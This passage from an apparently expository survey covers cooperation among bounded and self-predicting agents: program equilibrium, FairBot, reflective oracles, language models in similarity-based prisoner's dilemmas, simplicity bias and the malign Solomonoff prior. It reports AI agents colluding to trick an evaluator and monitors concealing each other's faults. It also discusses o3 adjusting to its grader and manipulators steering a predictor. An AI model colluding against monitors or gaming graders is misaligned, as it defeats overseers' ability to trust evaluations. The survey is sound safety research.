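Suppose the players meet for 100 rounds and both know it. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect throughout and each earns 100 instead of the 200 they would earn by always cooperating. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) notes that theorists usually avoid this backward induction by making the number of rounds infinite or unknown. A limit on the players' memory can also block it, even when the number of rounds is fixed and known.

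Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, which earns 201 instead of 200. But a player can do this only if it can tell when round 100 has arrived. Suppose each player is a finite automaton, whose next state depends only on its present state and the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat makes the same move in each of the first 99 rounds, so an automaton that returned to an earlier state during those rounds would repeat the same cooperative moves forever and never defect. It therefore needs 99 different states to cooperate and another to defect.

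With fewer than 100 states, a player can't earn more than 200 against tit-for-tat. Defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 3 + 1, the same as cooperating in both, and starting to defect earlier earns less. If both players have between 2 and 99 states, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat and cooperate throughout. Backward induction fails at its first step because neither player can tell which round is the last. The result for ideal agents, that every equilibrium leads to constant defection, no longer holds, although constant defection is still an equilibrium.

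A hundred states is only seven bits of memory, so this simple argument doesn't cover real computers. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes results that allow far more memory. Neyman's 1985 theorem is that for any whole number $k$ and any sufficiently large number of rounds $T$, an equilibrium comes within $1/k$ of the cooperative payoff per round if both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states. These players may have more than enough states to count the rounds. In an equilibrium, they can use up the spare states by following a long random pattern of moves and punishing any departure from it. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to cases where only one of the two automata has a subexponential number of states.

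If each player's number of states is exponential in the number of rounds, the result for idealized agents holds again. For 100 rounds, $2^{100}$ states are enough to give every possible history of the opponent's moves its own state. A player needs only 100 bits, or 13 bytes, to record which of these states it is in. For most software, then, the reversal matters only if the game is very long or using memory lowers a player's payoff.

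*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) considers players whose payoffs fall as they use more memory. Suppose the two states of tit-for-tat carry no penalty and each further state lowers a player's payoff by 0.001. Defecting in the last round gains 1 but requires counting the rounds, which takes one state per round, so it stops being worthwhile when the game has more than 1,002 rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) adds that if only one player is penalized for memory, both still cooperate in every round but the last. The penalized player plays tit-for-tat throughout, and the other defects in the last round.

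### Programs that read each other's code

Players who meet only once can't use any of these strategies, but they may be able to inspect each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because the opponent's program would defect against any other program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because an extra comment in one program's code makes both defect.

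A program called FairBot bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect both searches to fail because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

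The reason is Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for a self-modifying agent to trust its successor's proofs. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true" for some statement $p$, it can also prove $p$. Let $p$ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If $p$ has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $p$ is true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $p$.

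The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $\psi$, constructed to mean "if $\psi$ is provable, then $p$ is true".

1. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that $\psi$ is provable.
2. Together, $\psi$ and the fact that $\psi$ is provable imply $p$. So if $\psi$ is provable, $p$ is provable too.
3. The code shows that if $p$ is provable, it is true. So if $\psi$ is provable, $p$ is true.
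4. Step 3 is exactly what $\psi$ means, so the system has now proved $\psi$.
5. Since $\psi$ is provable, step 3 implies $p$.

At no point does either program have to cooperate on trust.

### What a proof budget changes

Mihály Bárász and colleagues used this argument in 2014 for agents that can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch gave each FairBot a budget of $k$ characters. Write $\Box_n\,p$ for "$p$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be the statement that two FairBots with budget $k$ cooperate. The bounded theorem is

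$$\vdash\forall k:\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\vdash\forall k>\hat k:\ p(k)$$

where $\vdash$ means that the system can prove what follows, and $\hat k$ is some threshold. For FairBot, $f(k)$ is simply $k$.

The theorem requires $f(k)$ to grow fast enough for the five steps to fit. The argument is the same for every $k$, except that larger values of $k$ take longer to write. Doubling the budget adds one binary digit, so a budget of a million characters takes only 20 digits to write. The system also has to prove statements about its own proofs, which makes the proofs longer. Critch expects this to multiply their length by at most a constant in a well-designed system. If so, $f(k)$ only has to grow faster than the logarithm of $k$, which a budget of $k$ characters easily does.

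FairBots therefore still cooperate with each other at every budget above the threshold, but the theorem doesn't give the threshold. Bounding the search makes FairBot computable, though the search can still be too slow to be practical. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ strings of 300 characters.

Critch also proves that programs with different code cooperate if each one cooperates whenever a short enough proof of the other's cooperation exists. Each program needs an extra allowance for reading its opponent. If proofs about proofs lengthen only by a constant factor, an allowance of $7\ell^2$ characters is enough for an opponent with $\ell$ characters of code, or seven million characters for one with a thousand.

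A search limit can change the outcome when one program's choice depends on another program's search failing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a program that searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it will defect against itself. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof would establish something false. Therefore no such proof exists and the program defects, but proving that it defects takes more than $k$ characters.

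A limit on proof length leaves the outcome of some games unknown. Suppose FairBot's opponent cooperates unless it can prove, within $k$ characters, that it is facing one particular rival program. The opponent always cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot is not that rival. To confirm this, FairBot has to prove that the opponent's search fails. With no limit on proof length, FairBot would find a proof and cooperate. With a limit of $k$ characters, nobody knows whether the proof fits, and the answer depends on an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be.

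Duclaux and colleagues used symmetry to settle another open case, in which FairBot plays CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it exploits CupodBot by defecting while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

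### Seeing only part of the code

Few agents can read each other completely. A company may let others query its model but keep the weights secret, or an agent may know only that its opponent comes from the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's code.

Cooperation disappears if players can deviate without detection. Suppose each player sees only how the other's program answers a set of test questions. A player could then submit a different program that gives the same answers but defects in the real game. If both players can always make such a substitution, the possible equilibrium outcomes (without randomizing) are exactly those of the original game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The test answers can therefore support cooperation only if they carry information about how the program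 will act in the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues tested intermediate cases with eight programs, including FairBot (which they call DupocBot) and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program had a level of caution, which was the minimum probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with that it needed before cooperating. In simulated populations, programs that earned more than average became more common.

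When signals grouped programs by behaviour and the required probability was 80 percent, only mutual defection was possible at 47 percent transparency. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50 percent, the transparency threshold was 14 percent with these signals and 7 percent with signals that grouped programs by similarity of code. With a required probability of 100 percent, cooperation needed full transparency.

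Two pairings among the eight programs depend on the open problem about consistency proofs. These thresholds are sharp partly because the main results assume that the required proofs don't fit the budget. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The results may also change with a different set of programs.

Designers may not want this kind of cooperation. Some safety methods depend on one AI system criticizing or monitoring another, and two systems that cooperate could conceal each other's faults. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Designers who use such methods therefore have a safety reason to control how much agents can learn about each other.

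### The regress of mutual prediction

Agents that can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's behaviour. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the other player's strategies and plays the best reply to it. But if the other player does the same, its strategy is a best reply to its own prior, which may include the first player's strategy. The usual convergence results require each prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategy the other player actually ends up with.

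In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a simple example in which this works. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players consider only strategies that cooperate until some round $t$ (which may be infinite) or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a patient player expects the other to start defecting in round 10, its best reply is to start in round 9, which is also one of these strategies. The same holds for the best reply to any prior over these strategies, so both players have a grain of truth.

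But this list is very short, and if we add strategies, it tends to no longer contain the best replies to its own strategies. Suppose each player considers every computable strategy. The best reply to a mixture of all programs is generally not computable, for much the same reason that AIXI isn't, so neither player's prior includes the other player's strategy. If we add these best replies to the list, the priors have to cover them too, and the best replies change again. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich class of strategies could contain its own best replies.

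The difficulty is clearest in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies. In this game, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's move with certainty and reply to it, no pair of moves would be consistent, because the loser would always want to switch.

Reflective oracles solve this by allowing random answers. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine output heads with probability above $p$?", even about machines that consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below $p$, but may answer at random when the two are equal. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output heads with probability above ½, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would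 never output heads, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output heads. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs heads with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle gives consistent answers about all machines at once.

With such an oracle, players can predict one another without simulating one another. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues consider all strategies that a program can compute with access to one reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy and the best replies to suitable priors over the class, which solves the grain-of-truth problem. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these priors eventually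 play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

In unknown games, Bayesian players may explore too little, as AIXI can. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. For any computable game and any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that each agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply approaches 1. This result doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate, since defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

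### What a limit-computable strategy can do by a deadline

Wyeth and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle and the strategies that use it are limit computable. A program that has to move within a second still can't tell whether its current answer is close to the right one, as with approximations of AIXI.

In a game, the error can also make the players' predictions inconsistent with each other, which the oracle was meant to prevent. Suppose two drivers approach each other and both want to keep to the same side. They can consistently both expect left or both expect right. If they run the same approximation but stop it at different times, one may act on an answer of left and the other on an answer of right. The theorems assume that all players have the same oracle, and two unfinished approximations may not give the same answers. So the limit result holds for programs that may run forever,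 but it provides no guarantee for players with a deadline.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In Wyeth and colleagues' model, players choose simultaneously and independently, given what they have seen. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player defects even against an exact copy of itself, because it treats the copy's move as fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption of independence. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Like Self-AIXI, they predict their own actions together with their observations, but their actions can also be evidence about the rest of the universe.

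This matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where both players are copies of one agent. Suppose an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, whichever choice that is. Treating its own choice as evidence, it expects

$$\text{cooperate: }2q\qquad\qquad\text{defect: }q+3(1-q)=3-2q$$

Cooperating is better when $q$ is above ¾. For perfect twins, $q$ is 1, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. A causal reasoner would still defect, because its choice doesn't cause its twin's.

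The agents' prior favours the idea that they are similar, even if nobody tells them so, because it gives more weight to shorter descriptions of the universe. Suppose an agent's program is 10,000 bits long. Once a description includes that program, adding a copy takes only a short instruction, while adding a particular unrelated program of the same length takes about 10,000 more bits. The prior therefore gives a copy far more weight than any single unrelated program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

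The paper replaces Nash equilibrium with two related concepts. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is the best one given the agent's beliefs about those similarities. Agents with a grain of truth provably converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. This makes cooperation possible for twins but doesn't guarantee it. Twins that have always defected have never seen what happens when one of them cooperates, so they may keep defecting because of a mistaken belief about it.

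The paper again uses reflective oracles to give the agents a grain of truth over all computable universes, so the difficulty with deadlines remains. But it suggests that language models resemble its agents in that they learn to predict actions and observations together. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models also treat their own choices as evidence about similar models.

### Language models that learn they are similar

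*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) put nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

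The models' written reasoning suggests why. Most often, a model treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With these payoffs, cooperating is then worth $2q$ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50 percent. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which gives the threshold of 75 percent calculated above. The models nearly always reasoned about their own payoff and rarely about the welfare of both players, so kindness doesn't seem to explain their cooperation. Their reasoning is close to that of the embedded agents.

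Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it couldn't influence the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of samples at a score of 80 percent, its highest rate, but never at a score of 100 percent. Each figure comes from only ten samples, but the models differ too much for a single rule to describe all language models. The study cites a finding by Anthropic that more capable models tended to view evidential reasoning more favourably, so they may also be more inclined to use it.

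An embedded agent infers from evidence how similar another agent is to it, and in the experiment many of these models didn't check that evidence. When the researchers told the models that a similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma usually identified it as meaningless. Even so, when that score was 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25 percent of cases and Gemma in about 67 percent. Some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

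The researchers then computed real similarity scores for pairs of models, either by measuring how often the two models gave the same answers on a benchmark or by asking each model to judge the similarity after reading the other's answers and reasoning. The models played against each other with these scores. An average payoff of 1 corresponds to constant mutual defection, and 2 to constant mutual cooperation.

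| Questions used for comparison | Payoff with measured agreement | Payoff with models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality traits | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows how unreliable the models' judgement can be. Their answers to the expert questions differed so much that the measured scores led almost every model to defect. But after reading each other's explanations, the models judged that they were similar to each other and mostly cooperated. Agreement on exam questions may not be a good guide to behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, but the models barely distinguished relevant comparisons from irrelevant ones.

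Cooperation also requires greater similarity in larger groups. The study defines an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing strategy expects each other player to make the same change with probability $b$. It proves that each player's payoff then falls short of the best that $n$ players could get by all acting alike by at most a fraction $1-b^{n-1}$ of the game's payoff range. At $b=0.9$, the maximum shortfall is 10 percent of that range for two players but 61 percent for ten. The models also cooperated less when there were more players.

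A model that cooperates because of a similarity score it hasn't checked can be exploited by an opponent that can fabricate the score. The opponent can defect and get a payoff of 3 while the model gets 0. FairBot can't be exploited by a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

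## Whether trained systems are close enough to the ideal

A theorem about AIXI applies to a language model only if the model resembles AIXI in the ways the proof relies on. The delusion box result applies to agents that compare plans by the reward they expect to observe, while the bound on AIXI's prediction errors does not depend on planning. A trained system may therefore be close enough to AIXI for one result but not for another.

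### Two claims about convergence

AIXI Labs, a safety organization that started in July 2026, bases its research on a belief about where AI is heading. It expects reinforcement learners that have long horizons and never stop learning to approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. *Announcing AIXI Labs* concedes that nobody has yet made this claim rigorous, and lists some of the gaps:

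- how to model an embedded agent that reasons about itself as it improves
- how limits on computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses
- how an ideal predictor should turn Solomonoff's prior, which leaves some probability unassigned, into a proper probability distribution
- whether some other limit computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's, in which case improving systems might approach that one instead

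A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of learners that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that the systems developers actually train converge to it as they become more capable. For example, raising AIXItl's limits on program length and running time brings it closer to AIXI, but this is not evidence of where gradient descent leads.

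The commenter's main reason for doubt is the objection already raised against the wireheading argument, that reward is a signal from developers but has no such role in the problem AIXI solves. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extended their argument to assistance games, but the commenter objects that they ranked the agent's hypotheses by a rough analogy with AIXI, which does not solve an assistance game.

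AIXI Labs replies, in effect, that AI has always used learned heuristics on problems that no efficient algorithm can solve in the worst case, and that today's systems already look more like AIXI than like the methods in reinforcement learning textbooks. In the discussion, a member of the organization calls language models the best known approximation to AIXI. But the team says it would, if anything, oppose training them to be more like AIXI. So how closely real systems come to resemble AIXI depends partly on what developers choose to build.

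AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner, and the evidence for a resemblance is much better for the predictor.

### What makes a predictor generalize

Suppose a function assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range, and we have seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, though about 288 quintillion functions fit these observations and exactly one in 19 of them gives any particular answer for 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use this example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* to explain the "no free lunch" theorems. A learner that treats all functions alike does no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Experience with earlier problems can't fix this, because learning from them which functions to expect is a problem of the same form. Every successful learner therefore starts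 with some preference that didn't come from data.

A preference for simplicity is the usual answer, but what counts as simple depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose accessibility instead, which is simplicity relative to the information one already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command. Let $q$ be all the background information, and let $M^q$ be the universal prior for a machine that can consult $q$. For any rival predictor $\mu_p$, which runs a program $p$, and any data $x$,

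$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c$$

Here $L$ is the total prediction loss on a logarithmic scale, $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ does not, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the machine. The proof introduces a universal predictor with $p$ as background information. This predictor does about as well as $p$ because it can run $p$. Its advantage over $M^q$ therefore comes only from the information $p$ contains about the data.

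Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses and the rival has the first 100 results stored in its code. The rival loses 900 bits, and $M^q$ loses about 1,000. The difference of about 100 bits comes from the stored results. Since no short program can create such information, nobody can design a predictor that beats $M^q$ by much without giving it some of the results in advance.

In this theorem, $M^q$ has unlimited time, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data to others. They call the evidence that neural networks come near this ideal preliminary. They cite a result by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Randomly chosen weights that happen to fit the data therefore tend to give a simple function. In an experiment, Jordi Grau-Moya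 and colleagues trained a network on the output of random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. No amount of training data determines what a network does on new inputs, so the data can't fully explain this success, and the network itself must have been biased toward some ways of generalizing over others.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) starts from similar evidence and concludes that Solomonoff's theory adds little to it. The evidence comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues, who drew the weights of a fully connected network at random and recorded which Boolean function it computed. A Boolean function gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs, so with seven inputs it is a list of 128 answers. The probability of each function roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ estimates the function's complexity from how much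 Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns, can shorten the list. If the match were exact, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would turn up about a thousand times as often as one with 30.

"Simplicity bias" therefore has a different meaning in each piece of work:

| Work | A function or sequence is simple if | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | a short program produces it | true by definition |
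| Buzaglo and colleagues | a narrow network can compute it | proof for wide networks with random weights |
| Arthur Jacot | a small circuit can compute it | proof under certain assumptions, for a measure that training may or may not minimize |
| Mingard and colleagues | Lempel-Ziv compression shortens it | measurements on Boolean functions |

A string can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. A short program can print the first million binary digits of pi, so the universal prior gives them far more weight than it gives a typical sequence of a million coin tosses. Yet Lempel-Ziv compression can hardly shorten them.

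Mingard and colleagues use Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for the length of the shortest program, and hope that the optimality of Solomonoff's method will help explain why networks generalize. Sterkenburg objects that almost anything counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, even a program that always predicts 1. For any predictor, one can choose the universal machine and the time limit so that only that predictor produces output in time.

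Every approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, which is success on all computable patterns. A program can defeat any such predictor by running it and always continuing the sequence with a digit to which it assigns no more probability than the other, much as some environments defeat any computable agent. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers should ask what a network's bias is and which data it suits, as they would for any other learning method.

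The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues also reject an absolute notion of simplicity, and they specify $M^q$ as their benchmark, which weakens the objection that anything approximates it. If a short program predicts some data much better than a network does, the network falls short of $M^q$. But we can never prove that a network is close to $M^q$, because an undiscovered program might do better.

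The evidence also has little bearing on the hypotheses that matter in alignment. Cohen's wireheading argument assumes that the agent's prior does not overwhelmingly favour "reward comes from the task" over "reward comes from the signal". Measurements on lists of 128 answers don't show how a language model would weigh those two hypotheses.

### A planner on top of a predictor

Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as resource-limited universal compression that improves with scale. To follow AIXI's recipe, developers would then add explicit planning, using extra computation to search whenever the model has to act. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a significant gap remains between the theory and today's practice, including in robust planning and continual learning. Developers also fine-tune the predictor with reinforcement learning, which changes how it tends to act but doesn't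 necessarily give it a procedure for comparing plans.

Suppose a system in the button machine has pressed A thousands of times and then reads a reliable notice that B now gives a reward of 1. A planner that understands the notice switches at once because its forecast for B has changed, but a policy switches only if it learned in training to act on notices. A modern language model very probably would switch, though we know this from experience with such models, not from any theorem about AIXI. A false notice that pressing B brings permanent punishment would affect the planner like a dogmatic prior, whereas a policy that still presses B once in a hundred times would soon discover the error.

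Several of the ideal results rely on a planner, and others do not:

| Ideal result | What the proof needs from the agent | Needs a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors stay bounded | a mixture that gives weight to the truth | no |
| The agent uses the delusion box | choice of the plan with the highest expected reward | yes |
| The agent keeps its utility function | comparison of successors by its present utility | yes |
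| A dogmatic prior stops exploration | forecasts of punishment that decide its actions | yes |
| Golden Handcuffs prevents new disasters | a forecast value that triggers deferral | yes |
| Exploration ends in destruction or incapacity | a guarantee of eventual optimality | no |
| Most permutations of utilities favour survival | choices that changes in utility can redirect | no |

Even when a theorem's proof assumes a planner, a trained policy may behave as the theorem describes, since training can produce a network that plans internally. The experiments that changed o3's beliefs about its grader give some evidence of this, because a model that changes its actions based on what it expects to earn approval is doing part of what a planner does.

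Developers could also settle whether a system has a planner by building one in. In the discussion of *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a commenter suggests a successor to MC-AIXI-CTW in which a language model proposes the possible actions and writes programs that calculate the reward. The team already calls roughly this idea MC-AIXI-LLM. The results that depend on a planner would apply more directly to such a system, though errors in the language model's forecasts would still weaken them.

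### Hypotheses that contain manipulators

If trained predictors do resemble the universal prior, they may share its faults. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the prior gives considerable weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to manipulate its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A very short program can compute a whole universe. Xu estimates that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read take about 16 bytes, and allows 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe where intelligent life evolves.
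2. The inhabitants work out that their universe is simple, so anyone who uses the universal prior gives some weight to whatever appears in that cell.
3. They make the cell display correct predictions of another world's data. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of their universe, as it would for any accurate hypothesis.
4. When someone in the other world relies on the prior for an important decision, they change the display to get the decision they want.

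The plan to deceive adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants think of it themselves. The honest rival program has to specify our laws of physics and pick out the one stream of data that the predictor sees, which may take many bits. The inhabitants can save bits by concentrating on the targets they care about. Xu guesses that they might target only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and only one in a thousand decisions. With the one-in-a-billion figure, each target gets $10^{12}$ times as much weight, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about 40 bits.

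This argument depends on ignoring running time. To predict the next letter someone types, the manipulators' program has to compute the whole evolution of life in one universe and then a simulation of another. The universal prior doesn't penalize this computation, but a speed prior does, for example by dividing each program's weight by its number of steps. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and runs for $10^{12}$ steps, while the manipulators' program has 960 bits and runs for $10^{30}$. Under the universal prior, the manipulators' program has $2^{40}$ times the weight of the honest one. Dividing by running time is equivalent to adding about 40 bits to the honest program and about 100 to the manipulators', which makes the honest program about a million times as likely as the other.

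A preference for speed may not remove the danger entirely. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that even a very fast program can contain a slower one with aims of its own. For example, a quick way to classify images might be to search for a neural network that does it and then run that network. Searching for a faster network would take longer, so the fastest program overall may use a network that is slower than necessary, and that network could use the extra time for manipulation.

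A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) prefers a strict cut-off that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This predictor is computable and keeps the usual error bound, under which its total loss exceeds that of any $\ell$-bit predictor within the limits by at most about $\ell$ bits. Another commenter replies that a cut-off would usually exclude our own universe, which is extremely slow to compute, so the surviving hypotheses would be shortcuts rather than descriptions of reality. The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. With $\ell=1{,}000$, the predictor could give the truth a probability of one in a million on 50 occasions. A malign hypothesis would lose nearly all its weight after causing such an error, but one error at the right moment might be enough for it to succeed.

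In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that the manipulators could carry out their plan. They can influence a predictor that uses the universal prior exactly, but they live in a computable universe, so they can't compute that prior or simulate the predictor. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but practical predictors favour fast programs and would give a slow universe like theirs hardly any weight, so the manipulators couldn't influence them. A commenter replies that rough knowledge may be enough, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without copying the government and all ten experts.

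Wyeth, now at AIXI Labs, used to think that if the ideal predictor gives serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should too. A problem of embeddedness partly changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world, so it can't rule out that its data come from the middle of a star. It therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data belong to a decision maker. The hypothesis that manipulators are running a simulation needs almost no extra bits for this, because manipulators would only bother to simulate decision makers.

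Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care what happens in other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

A reviewer commenting on Xu's essay defends a version of the argument that doesn't rely on ignoring running time. A powerful predictor could reason in general terms about which civilizations would simulate a world like its own, and decide that it was probably in one of their simulations, without having to run another universe. According to the reviewer, this requires a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning ability, and hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations. Speed priors and neural networks could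 meet these conditions. Another commenter finds it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident in such an abstract argument, because one could always doubt the whole line of reasoning.

Christiano's original argument is therefore weak against a predictor that heavily penalizes running time. The review's version still applies, but there the danger comes from what the predictor can reason about, so it hardly matters whether the predictor approximates Solomonoff's. Testing this version would require finding out what a trained model infers about the source of its inputs. Models such as o3 already speculate about hidden tests, but they have ordinary evidence for this, since many of their inputs are tests.

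### What ideal models are good for

According to an older defence, ideal models can be useful even if no one builds anything like them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare the study of AIXI to Richard Feynman's observation in 1959 that the laws of physics allow an encyclopedia to fit on the head of a pin. No laboratory could do it then, but in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Their closest precedent comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it processes, which later research could then address. A mathematical model can reveal a danger in a whole class of future agents before any of them exist to be tested or formally verified.

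Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI from this method because it is uncomputable. They use finite variants, for worlds with finite information, and state that their results don't depend on infinite computation. That is true of the delusion box argument, which needs a planner and certain beliefs but no infinite search. But a finite agent may still be far too slow to be practical. Feynman's example also differs because the laws of physics constrain every device, while a theorem about reward maximizers applies only to agents that maximize reward.

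A commenter on nostalgebraist's post defends idealization by comparing it to the analysis of algorithms, where theorists calculate the worst-case running time and then learn when real programs do better. The commenter suggests working out the ideal case and then correcting for the most important differences. nostalgebraist replies that some ideal models are wrong however little they differ from reality. Air has very little viscosity, but it is enough to form a thin layer of slowed air along an aircraft's wing, and engineers who ignore viscosity will misjudge the forces on the wing.

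For goal preservation, the ideal agent is a good guide to an agent with a slightly wrong utility function, but not to one that maximizes slightly imperfectly over an endless life. So to apply a conclusion about ideal agents to a nearly ideal system, we also need to know how the conclusion changes as the system's remaining difference from the ideal shrinks.

AIXI Labs argues that there is no better starting point than AIXI, because provably efficient algorithms exist only for environments much simpler than the real world, and a theory of safety that required them would practically have to replace deep learning. Wyeth provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This stance doesn't require trained systems to converge to AIXI, so it is much easier to defend than the claim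 that they do.

Studying a perfect optimizer can reveal in advance only the dangers that optimization causes. Metoyer's agents with the reward button failed because they learned badly, and analyzing the optimal policy would not have revealed that.
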